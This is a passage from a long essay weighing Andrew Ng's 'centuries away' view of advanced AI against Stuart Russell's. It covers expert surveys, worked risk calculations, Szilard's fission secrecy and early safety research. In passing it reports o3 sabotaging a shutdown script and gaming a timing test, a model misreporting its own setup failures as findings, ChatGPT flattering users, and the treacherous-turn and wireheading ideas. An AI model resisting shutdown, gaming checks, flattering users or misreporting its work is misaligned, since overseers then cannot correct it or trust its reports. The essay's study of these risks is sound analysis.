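or about 1 in 15. Even a guess of 1,000 years leaves about 1 in 50. The chance falls steeply if several breakthroughs have to follow one another, as Brooks believed. With three in a row, and the same 300-year guess for the whole sequence, it is about 1 in 400.

The argument in Russell's slides requires only a "non-negligible possibility in the medium term". A 1 in 15 chance meets that standard, but people could reasonably disagree about whether 1 in 400 does. Someone could therefore accept Ng's figure and still side with Russell, depending on how many ideas they thought were missing.

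Physicists had a similar argument in early 1939. Szilard later recalled that Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. When Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said about ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if people might die of it. Fermi's own reactor sustained a chain reaction in uranium less than four years later.

Most experts who gave odds on advanced AI before Ng's interview talked of decades. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll of four groups of experts from 2012 and 2013. The median estimates were a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, with superintelligence less than 30 years later. The figures MIRI quoted against Lanier came from one of the four groups. Some of the others had attended conferences on general AI, and such attendees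 are probably keener on the idea than most researchers. Still, Ng's figure was well outside the range that these experts thought likely.

### What one failed denial proves

The moonshine story doesn't show how often experts say a technology is far off when it is near, or how often they say so when it really is far off. A listener needs both rates to judge how much such a forecast is worth.

An invented example shows how much depends on them. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that some technology is near. Experts dismiss 90% of the technologies that are far off and 30% of those that are near. After hearing a dismissal, the listener should lower the chance to

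(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.036,

or less than 4%. If experts dismiss 90% of the near ones as well, the chance stays at 10% and the dismissal was worth nothing. Rutherford's remark is compatible with both.

In AI, the famous forecasting mistakes were mostly too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Simon and Minsky were as eminent in AI as Rutherford was in nuclear physics, but anyone who trusted their forecasts would have spent the 1970s preparing for machines that did not arrive.

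In an Oxford lecture, Brooks (2018) went further back, to Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a billion bits of storage would often pass for a person in a typed conversation. He even estimated the labour. Sixty programmers who each wrote a thousand digits a day would need fifty years:

60 × 50 × 333 × 1,000 ≈ 1,000,000,000.

Turing compared the total with the size of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Brooks checked Turing's figure for the encyclopaedia by counting a page of his own copy of the same edition, and found it about right. Computers reached a billion bits well before 2000, but nobody had written the program. Turing could measure storage and typing speed but not how many ideas were missing.

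These failures do not support a forecast of "centuries". A twenty-year forecast fails if advanced AI has not arrived after twenty years, whereas a forecast of centuries can be refuted only if AI arrives sooner. By 2014 Simon's forecast had long since failed, and it was too early to confirm Brooks's. A list of refuted predictions will therefore contain many short forecasts even if long ones are no more accurate. The report on 95 predictions that Brooks cited in 2014 is better evidence than a list of famous blunders, because its predictions were not chosen for having failed. It suggested that experts were no better at predicting AI than anyone else.

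*The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, which Brooks published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2017, made the fullest case against forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon. Three of his seven sins bear on timelines. Brooks argued that people see a machine perform one task and assume it has the general competence of a person who can do that task. They also assume that exponential growth will continue indefinitely. His counterexample was the iPod, whose storage doubled about every year for several years and then nearly stopped growing because customers had no use for more. Finally, people forget how slowly companies and factories replace what they already own.

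Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued nearly the opposite that same month in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. His examples were as selective as Russell's. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. Fermi doubted the chain reaction that he later produced. But Yudkowsky more carefully concluded that people who don't yet know how to build something feel equally far from it whether it is two years away or fifty, not that "fifty years" usually turns out to mean two. In terms of the calculation above, experts would then dismiss near and far technologies about equally often, so their dismissals would carry almost no information.

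His title refers to an experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room. Most students who were alone reported it, but most who sat with two actors ignoring the smoke did not. A fire alarm helps because it makes leaving socially acceptable. Yudkowsky expected no such signal for AI, and thought researchers would keep calling advanced AI distant until very late. The surveys of AI researchers partly test that prediction.

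### What researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues sent a survey invitation to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people they contacted between May and June 2016, 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting only people with strong views. Respondents were similar in seniority and region to a sample of non-respondents, but had somewhat fewer citations.

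The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a harder standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which required a machine to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

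These researchers' estimates partly agreed with both sides. They thought advanced AI was most likely decades away, which fits the sceptics' view, but they also gave it a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2025, the kind of early possibility that Russell wanted people to take seriously.

The forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. Respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a question that sounds almost the same: when would machines be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans? The figure for even odds was then 122 years. Forecasts also varied by region. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave 30 years for high-level machine intelligence, and those who had studied in North America gave 74. For all occupations, the North American group gave 169 years.

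Ng's "hundreds of years" was therefore less unusual than the headline result suggests. An American researcher who thought about jobs, as Ng usually did, might well have given a similar figure. But if asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" adds 77 years to the forecast, the respondents can't have had a firm estimate for either.

Survey respondents also read an excerpt from Russell's argument about machines that pursue the wrong objective, taken from the Edge comment in which he told the moonshine story. Only 11% thought the argument did not point to a real problem, and another 19% thought the problem was real but unimportant. The other 70% considered it at least moderately important, including 5% who ranked it among the most important problems in the field.

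The respondents were closer to Ng on whether to work on the problem now. About 63% considered such work less valuable than work on other problems, and only about 8% considered it more valuable. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them thought both that Russell had identified a problem of some importance and that other work was currently more valuable. Ng had taken almost the same position in February 2015, before he started describing the concern as a phantom.

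### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The group repeated the survey in 2022 and in the autumn of 2023 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). For the 2023 round, they invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%.

| Survey | 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
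|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 50% date hardly moved for six years. It then came forward by thirteen years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The dates for 32 narrower tasks that had also appeared in the earlier survey came forward by only one year on average. It is hard to see what reasoning could have moved the 50% date so far when the narrower tasks were barely closer. Respondents were probably reacting to a general impression that AI was advancing quickly.

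The format of the question also mattered as much as before. Half the respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The first group put even odds at 17 years away and the second at 34. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million, depending on how the question was asked. Averaging many people's forecasts can still be useful when individuals are unreliable, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

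In 2023, 54% of respondents gave Russell's problem one of the two highest ratings for importance, up from 39% in 2016. The share who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from 33% to 57%. Respondents still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems.

More recent forecasts give earlier dates, though they come from different sources. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power had settled on the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts, which gave 2047, was already more than two years old. Nobody can yet say which is right, but none of these central estimates puts general AI centuries away.

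### Ng's example of machine translation

In February 2015 Ng told Splinter one reason he thought human-level AI needed new ideas. English-to-Chinese translation programs had "read" nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, far more than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

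Translation improved much faster than this suggested. In March 2018, three years after the interview, Microsoft researchers announced that their system matched professional translators on a set of Chinese news stories translated into English. Other researchers soon showed that this held for isolated sentences, but that readers still preferred human translations of whole documents. Respondents to the 2016 survey had expected machines to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024. General-purpose chatbots have since reached that standard for widely spoken languages.

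Ng's observation was nevertheless correct, because the systems that caught up still needed vastly more text than a person does. Engineers never closed that gap, but they made it matter less by supplying even more text and computing power. Ng was also right that better systems would need new ideas. Google researchers published the most important one, the transformer, in June 2017. It is a network design that lets a program weigh every word in a passage against every other, and the researchers tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Almost all large language models now use some version of it.

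The new idea arrived 28 months after Ng had cited translation as evidence that human-level AI required one. His argument showed that an idea was missing, but not how long it would take to find, which may be two years or two hundred. Every timeline based on the present limits of machines has the same problem, including timelines much shorter than Ng's.

Ng also made a guess in the interview that is easier to check. He thought computers would some day be creative, though this "might be hundreds of years from now". In November 2026, Mollick asked Anthropic's new model for the most impressive thing it could make, and it produced a video with a twist ending (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He saw creativity and judgment in it, roughly at the level of a human expert. This is one enthusiast's opinion of a single video and doesn't settle what creativity is, but few people would now say that creative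 computers are centuries away.

### How capable AI was in late 2026

Experts' forecasts for mathematics were also decades too late. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected machines to be routinely proving theorems fit for top journals in about 43 years. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to solve long-standing open problems in 27 years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its 2026 model, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

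Survey respondents gave too early a date for at least one physical task. In 2016 the median respondent expected that in less than six years a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee. In 2023 respondents still placed this in the future. Brooks, who builds robots, had complained for years that people underestimate how hard it is to handle ordinary objects, and he was more accurate about this than the researchers surveyed.

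Timelines depend most on how quickly AI research becomes automated, because of Good's argument that machines that design machines could improve quickly. North American respondents in 2016 thought it would be 124 years before a machine could do an AI researcher's job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that job in October: choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The model being tested could only describe experiments. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote the code and ran them, so being better at programming gave a model no advantage. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, without AI help in designing the experiments, and the best human attempt on each of the eight tasks became the standard.

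If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every fourteen months before that.

This is strong evidence against the survey's 124 years, but weaker evidence that explosive growth has begun. The faster trend covers only ten months. If it continued for two more years, models would become 256 times as efficient again, which is the kind of extrapolation Brooks warned against with his iPod example. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing the models had used, they found no acceleration, as that measure had doubled every 14.6 months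 throughout. They had also deliberately chosen tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check.

Models do less well when the answer is harder to check. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models read recent papers on language processing, propose follow-up experiments and rank them. A separate program then tried all 415 experiments. Other models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. But the experiments the models ranked first were not shown to be better than the ones they had written down first. Because models also did the judging, this result depends on the same kind of judgment it tests, but it is still a useful caution against reading too much into a score of 2.3.

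Epoch AI, an institute that tracks progress in the field, ran a more practical test by giving models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and every task would have been sent back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six met the standard, although two led Epoch's general index of capabilities.

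Epoch's test is harder to pass than it looks, because the institute drops tasks once models can do them, leaving only those that models still fail. It had already removed one kind of basic chart, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right at the first attempt and which Epoch now partly automates. Models improved very quickly on other tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that in six months the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy game to winning more than 90% of their runs at its basic level.

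Whether all this amounts to human-level AI depends on the definition. Mollick used a generous one, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and answered "almost". His definition leaves out physical work and dealings with other people, so a machine could meet it and still fall well short of the survey's standard, which covers every task. Ng had used the term without defining it. On any of these definitions, the systems of 2026 were much closer to human level than people who expected to wait centuries would have predicted.

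### Capability and its effects

Some people who take this progress seriously still expect its effects to be slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations can change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found safe ways to shorten them. In an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but did not behave like a new species.

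They also doubt that AI can do open-ended research yet. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on those that are not, which would explain why *TasteVal* and Epoch's tests give such different impressions.

Their argument is a better defence of patience than Ng's figure because it doesn't require anyone to guess when a breakthrough will come. It works best for effects that depend on people choosing to use AI, such as job losses. It is less reassuring about a machine out of human control, which would not need hospitals or companies to adopt it. Such a machine would still need access to money, equipment or people, and Kapoor and colleagues want society to strengthen its defences against such access.

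Events since 2015 weaken the Mars analogy but don't refute it. Ng's estimate of centuries was for AI that turns evil, and nobody has seen whether that will happen. But he based the estimate largely on the gap between machines and human ability, which shrank more in eleven years than he had given anyone reason to expect. Someone who used the analogy in 2026 would need another reason to think the danger remote. Ng, who stopped using it some time after 2017, found other reasons.

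Russell was right that confident talk of centuries was unsafe, but AI progress was more gradual than the breakthrough in his story, which came in a single day on a walk through London. In 2014, researchers introduced a way for translation programs to attend to particular words, and in 2017 they introduced the transformer. They then trained much larger networks on much more text, adjusted them using people's ratings of their answers, and taught them to reason through problems by trial and error. Each step took months or years, and researchers published most of them. Russell had expected human-level AI to require several breakthroughs, so this slower pace fits his 2017 position better than it fits his story.

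Even when AI research was published openly, people could miss its importance. In 2018 Brooks told an Oxford audience that revolutionary ideas in AI come slowly, and his example was deep learning, which he counted as nine years old. The transformer paper had come out in 2017. The surveyed researchers were also slow to react, bringing their 50% date forward by only one year between 2016 and 2022, while colleagues were building the systems that would lead them to bring it forward by thirteen. Yudkowsky had predicted roughly this, but he had also thought that no event would act as a "fire alarm" for advanced AI, and the release of ChatGPT then worked rather like one.

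## When work on a distant danger should begin

In October 2019, Russell illustrated the importance of lead time by imagining a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it. If engineers needed fifteen years to build and launch something that could deflect it, they would have to start by 2054.

Russell expected an emergency project to start at once, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. Suppose the engineers expect to need ten years but see a 1 in 10 chance of needing forty. If they wait until 2049, they will have 20 years, twice the time they expect to need, but they will still run a 1 in 10 risk that the asteroid arrives before they are ready.

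Astronomers could give a date for the asteroid's impact, which nobody can do for advanced AI. Engineers would also know that they had to change its course slightly, and they could start designing rockets immediately. Russell's example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a distant danger can always wait, but it rests on the assumption that early work would help, which Ng doubted.

### A worked example

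Some invented figures show how much the usefulness of early work matters. Suppose that the danger has a 1% chance of arriving in any given year, and that a solution takes 20 years of work. If people start now, the chance that the danger arrives before they finish is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

If they wait 20 years before starting, they finish after 40 years, and the chance is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33.

Keeping watch and starting work when the danger looked close would not help. A reader of Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) compared uncertainty about when the danger will arrive to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The player always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. In the same way, a danger with a 1% chance of arriving each year is always 100 years away on average. People who planned to start once the expected wait fell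 to 20 years would never start, unless they learned something new.

With Ng's longer timeline, the risk is smaller, but waiting still nearly doubles it. If the danger is as likely as not to arrive within 300 years, with the same chance every year, starting now leaves a risk of about 4.5% and waiting 20 years leaves about 8.8%. A person with other urgent things to do might accept the difference of about four percentage points.

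Ng objected to the assumption that the first 20 years of work would be useful. If that work contributes nothing, people who start now finish no sooner than people who wait. If it is half as useful as later work, those 20 years are equivalent to ten later ones, and people who start now finish after 30 years.

| Usefulness of the first 20 years of work | Years until the solution is ready | Chance that the danger arrives first |
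|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 | 18% |
| Half | 30 | 26% |
| One tenth | 38 | 32% |
| None | 40 | 33% |

Ng and Russell could therefore agree on the 1% and the 20 years and still disagree about whether to start now. If the danger is extinction and the cost is a few dozen salaries, early work can be worth doing even if it isn't very useful, because work a tenth as useful as it could be still lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. But it has to be of some use, and most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 thought such work was less valuable than work on other problems.

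### The case for waiting

People who wait to work on a distant danger will know more about it. Sceptics in 2015 imagined Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945. He might have recommended locking punched cards in a box to keep them from German spies. He could hardly have thought of protecting a computer network, because none existed.

Safety researchers expected to be in something like Turing's position. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had a grant to study which projects would do most to reduce the risk from superintelligence. According to his project summary, which Kumar reproduced in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (2016), he did not expect such systems to have the same architectures as those of the day. Nine months later, Google researchers published the transformer. Anyone who had spent 2016 on safety measures that depended on the details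 of an older network design would have had to start again.

But some work on computer security was already possible in 1945. That year Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proved in a classified report that a cipher is unbreakable if its key is random, at least as long as the message, and never used twice. The proof applies to every computer built since. Shannon could do this work because it depended on what a message is and hardly at all on the machine used to attack the cipher.

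Advocates of an early start hoped to find problems like Shannon's. One candidate was wireheading, the problem that a machine that learns by maximising a reward signal may take control of the signal because that is the easiest way to get more reward. The name comes from experiments in which people with electrodes in the brain's reward centres pressed a button to stimulate them thousands of times and lost interest in everything else. Researchers could study wireheading in 2015 by assuming that future machines would learn from rewards, as the leading models of 2026 do for part of their training.

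The advocates also doubted that better knowledge would come in time. A machine that people can still switch off has a reason to behave well, whatever its objective, and may behave quite differently once nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Tests on the weaker machine would give people false confidence. If a human-level machine could improve itself into a superintelligence within months, researchers would have only those months to apply what they had learned. Both arguments favour thinking ahead, though they make the early work harder to trust. If experiments on existing machines can mislead, researchers have to rely on reasoning alone and may not discover their mistakes.

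People who wait will probably also have more money and more colleagues. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculated that the United States spent about $15 million on its bomb programme in the first three years of government support and more than a hundred times as much in the last three. In the worked example, if a richer and more worried generation could do the 20 years of work in five, people who waited 20 years would finish 25 years from now. The chance that the danger arrived first would be 22%, not much worse than the 18% from starting now. Later researchers can catch up this way only on work that goes faster with more people. Many researchers can run experiments at the same time, but they can't always shorten an argument in which each step depends on the last.

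### What to do first

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute, had considered this problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) says that Ord's considerations mostly favour leaving direct work on a risk until later. In the short term, they favour choosing a direction and helping the field grow, for example by encouraging people to train for it.

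That view is closer to Ng's than one might expect from a man who took extinction seriously. Ng could have accepted that the technical work should mostly come later. But someone has to do the preparatory work first, and a field that recruits nobody for twenty years will have no experienced people when the technical work becomes possible.

Cotton-Barratt thought that uncertainty about when AI will arrive strengthened the case for direct work now. If it arrives in 15 years, only people who are already available can help, whereas if it arrives in 60, thousands of people not yet trained will have had a chance to work on the problem. He therefore compared early work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with early work aimed at AI that arrives in the 50 years after that.

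His model assumes that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the work done, so that going from 10 to 20 years of research helps as much as going from 100 to 200. An extra year is then worth ten times as much when the total is ten times smaller. He asked colleagues at the institute for estimates and took the medians. They thought early arrival about 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. They thought work on it 1.5 times as well targeted, because people can see more clearly what the near future will require. And they expected late AI to receive ten times as much work in total before anyone needed the answer:

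0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

An extra year of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as an extra year on late AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

A second model gave a different answer. In it, work done today attracts more work later, and the total keeps growing exponentially until the danger arrives. What matters then is how much people have already done on each problem, and the median estimate was three times as much for late AI:

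0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

On that model, work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and hesitated to take either result at face value. He was right to hesitate, because multiplying his colleagues' lowest estimates for the first model gives about 0.1, and multiplying their highest gives about 150. The reasoning about scarce early work is sound, but the numbers are too uncertain to determine how much early work people should do.

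The work needed also depends on which period it is meant to prepare for. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives climate change as an example. If climate change does enormous damage within ten years, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback, whereas damage later in the century is more likely to come from steadily accumulating warming. Preparing for one would do little to prepare for the other.

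Cotton-Barratt also argued, less mathematically, that people neglect dangers that might come early because they hate to look silly. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, a researcher who spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99% chance of seeing everybody conclude that the work was pointless, even if it was a good bet at the time. Ng's comparison with Mars probably added to that embarrassment.

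None of this would have persuaded Ng by itself, because Cotton-Barratt assumed that work on AI safety was valuable and asked only how to divide it up. Yudkowsky challenged the case for waiting more directly. He wrote that if aliens were due in thirty years and someone proposed to do nothing yet, sensible people would ask for a schedule of what to do and how long before the arrival to begin. Someone without a schedule, he argued, was just procrastinating. Ng did not offer a schedule in his interviews. The closest he came was to point out that nobody had landed on Mars yet, but he never said what development in AI would be equivalent to a Mars landing.

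### Szilard's preparations

Szilard started preparing for nuclear weapons more than five years before anyone discovered fission. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a 72-page study of his efforts by Katja Grace, who also led the surveys of AI researchers. MIRI wanted to know whether, as people sometimes said, Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. It had an interest in finding that early preparation works, but Grace's conclusions are mixed.

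Szilard's secret patent achieved very little. Grace could not tell whether he meant it to hide the idea or to interest the military, and concluded that it did neither. Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans and hoped the British government would pay for research. Wellerstein thought the patent's main benefit was to keep Szilard interested in the subject until news of fission came.

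Szilard recalled that even he gave up on the chain reaction after some experiments on indium failed. He wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent on 21 December 1938, the same month that Hahn and Strassmann found barium. He heard about fission in January and cancelled the letter by telegram.

Szilard's plan for secrecy was more practical. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart describes a 1935 letter in which Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists already thought his chain reaction was unworkable. They also disliked secrecy in science and suspected that he wanted the patents for the money.

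Szilard tried again in early 1939. Fermi first responded "Nuts!", then explained that he put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent, which Rabi refused to call remote. Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Ng and Russell disagreed about AI risk in much the same way.

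On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing, and he would send a cable if they agreed to do so. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

There was still something to hide, because nobody had published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was likely. Fermi opposed secrecy but agreed to go along with the majority. At the end of March Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan much like the one from 1935. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Patrick Blackett and John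 Cockcroft promised British support. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but agreed to cooperate.

The French refused. They had read a news report suggesting that Americans were already publishing the important results. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and feared losing the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to approach their governments. Weart judges that the secrecy plan came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously".

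Secrecy about fission took longer to arrange than the time available. Szilard had about three months between hearing of fission and the French paper of April. American physicists had no working system of censorship until June 1940, some 17 months after the news of fission, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to let a committee check papers on uranium. An earlier start on the agreement might have helped, where an earlier start on the physics would not, but Szilard had tried in 1935 and nobody had listened. Some preparations have to wait until other people are frightened enough to join in. By June 1940 Germany was defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme only six months before.

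Szilard was more successful with individual papers in 1940. He asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of his department took Szilard's side. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that graphite was unsuitable, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper in which Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium.

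Weart thinks Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war if Fermi had published it. Ord gives a reason to doubt this. Soviet physicists published the useful properties of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the countries that could have benefited seem not to have noticed. Grace concluded that, as far as anyone could have judged beforehand, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

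Starting early could also have made things worse. According to Hargittai, Szilard was later glad that he had not begun his search for a chain reaction in Britain, because the search might have given Germany the bomb first. If someone had funded his plan to test every element, he might have stumbled on fission in uranium several years before the war, when German physics was strong and hardly anyone would have kept the result secret.

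Szilard's years of preparation gave him a useful plan and helped him understand the news quickly, but they did not give him a technical solution. The physicists who told him in 1935 that he had nothing definite to study were largely right about the technical work, but they were wrong to conclude that there was nothing to discuss.

### Safety research from 2014 to 2017

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky responded to the claim that no productive work was possible. He listed three papers that set out research programmes for AI safety, and suggested that researchers who thought all three worthless spend two full hours trying to think of something better. One reader thought AI was probably further off than Yudkowsky believed, but she agreed that some of the work at MIRI and OpenAI was probably relevant. She did not do safety research herself, mainly because the job she could do was in applications.

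One of the three papers was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes as a landmark of 2016. Its first author, Dario Amodei, had worked in Ng's laboratory at Baidu the year before. The paper lists ways ordinary learning systems could go wrong. One is reward hacking, in which a machine gets a high score without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera.

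This warning proved accurate. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated when asked to write a faster program. The model found the correct answer, which the grading software had already worked out, and interfered with the timing of the test. The researchers had described this problem in 2016, years before anyone built such a model, but that was not enough to prevent it.

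Research on learning from human preferences produced a method that companies use. In June 2017, the month the transformer was introduced, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was closer to what they wanted. One network learned to predict the answers, and a second learned to behave in ways that the first would rate highly. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had managed to write a good numerical objective. OpenAI later used the same approach to train its language models, including ChatGPT, to follow instructions.

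Just over two years after Ng's first Mars remark, researchers had a technique that companies still used in 2025, and they had found it by experimenting with the kind of networks Ng himself built. Ng could reply that this was ordinary engineering, which he had never opposed, and that it made chatbots more useful without showing that anyone could control a superintelligence. The technique may also have shortened the time available, since it helped make ChatGPT a success, which drew more money into the race for better models. Szilard's research could also have shortened the time available if anyone had funded it.

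MIRI's more abstract work has been much less useful so far. In this programme, another of the three on Yudkowsky's list, researchers studied how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and how it could trust an improved version of itself. In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Mathematicians admired it, but it requires far too much computation to be practical, and companies do not use it to train or control language models. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

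"The Off-Switch Game," by Russell and his colleagues, is somewhere between these cases. It correctly identified a problem that later appeared in tests. In May 2025 the research group Palisade reported that o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. But the paper's proposed solution was a machine that tracks its uncertainty about what people want, and companies did not build their language models that way.

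Most of the early work that lasted either described a general way for learning systems to fail or came from experiments on existing systems. Ng was partly right that researchers need something definite to study, but by 2015 they had more of it than he allowed. Their most successful method relies on people to recognise good behaviour, so nobody knows whether it will keep working. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and partly blamed training that rewarded answers users had given a thumbs-up. Users could see that they were being flattered, but they would have much more trouble rating a machine whose work they could not follow.

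## Whether ordinary AI research leads to the danger

Safety researchers can learn from existing systems only if dangerous AI will develop from them. Russell thought it would, but Ng thought it would need something his field was not close to building, perhaps sentience. In February 2015 he told Splinter that computers were becoming more intelligent, which was useful in search engines, speech recognition and self-driving cars, but that most of the people he talked to did not think they were on the path to "sentience and consciousness".

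The interviewer had asked about mischief and extinction, so Ng seems to have assumed that a machine would have to be sentient to turn against people. Russell had rejected that assumption three months earlier in *Of Myths and Moonshine*, where he wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He judged a decision by how much it was likely to advance the objective people had given the machine. A chess program makes very good decisions by that measure, though hardly anyone thinks it has feelings.

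The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, takes the same approach. It defines deception, for example, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and makes no assumption about whether the machine is conscious.

Russell's argument didn't depend on machines being sentient, but to show that the danger is real, he still had to explain why a machine that skilfully pursues an ordinary objective would do serious harm.

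### Variables that nobody counted

Russell's explanation is mathematical. He wrote that when a machine's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often set the others to extreme values, and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those.

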